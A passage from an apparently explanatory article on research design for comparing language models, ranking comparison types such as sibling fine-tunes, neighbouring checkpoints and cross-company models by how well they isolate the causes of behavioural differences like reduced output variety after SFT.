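The news summaries gave nearly the opposite result, with tuning mattering far more than size. The how-to prompts included examples that showed the base models what to write, and the task requires practical knowledge, which larger models tend to have more of. Whether size or tuning matters more depends on the task and the prompt, even when the models are well matched. The Olmo figures don't fully isolate the effect of size either, because each size had its own pretraining run and those runs may have differed in other ways.

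### Ranking the comparisons

The table lists common designs from the strongest evidence about causes to the weakest:

| Comparison | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one base model, trained with a single difference | Llama 3.2 3B tuned with and without a chat template | The effect of that difference | Whether other models and sizes respond the same way |
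| Neighbouring checkpoints in a documented lineage | Olmo 3 before and after DPO | The effect of one stage, including its data | Whether the method or the data caused it |
| A base model and its released assistant version | Llama 3.1 8B | The effect of post-training as a whole | Which stage caused it |
| Successive models from one company, partly documented | davinci and text-davinci-002 | That the models behave differently | Whether the base model or the tuning changed their behaviour |
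| Models from different companies, sizes unknown | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Which one does better on the test | Nearly everything about the cause |

The order assumes that the prompts and sampling settings match. A comparison of neighbouring checkpoints that used different formats can be less informative than a comparison of a base model and its assistant version that used the same format throughout. Repeating a comparison at two or more model sizes strengthens it by showing whether the effect depends on size.

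A weak comparison is more informative when a stronger one supports the same conclusion. Comparing davinci with text-davinci-002 isn't enough to establish whether SFT made the newer model repeat itself. But in both the Think and Instruct lineages of Olmo 3, SFT removed much of the base model's variety before preference training. This makes FeedME a credible explanation for the identical replies about bugs, although text-davinci-002 may still have learned some of its behavior from the outputs of an RLHF model.
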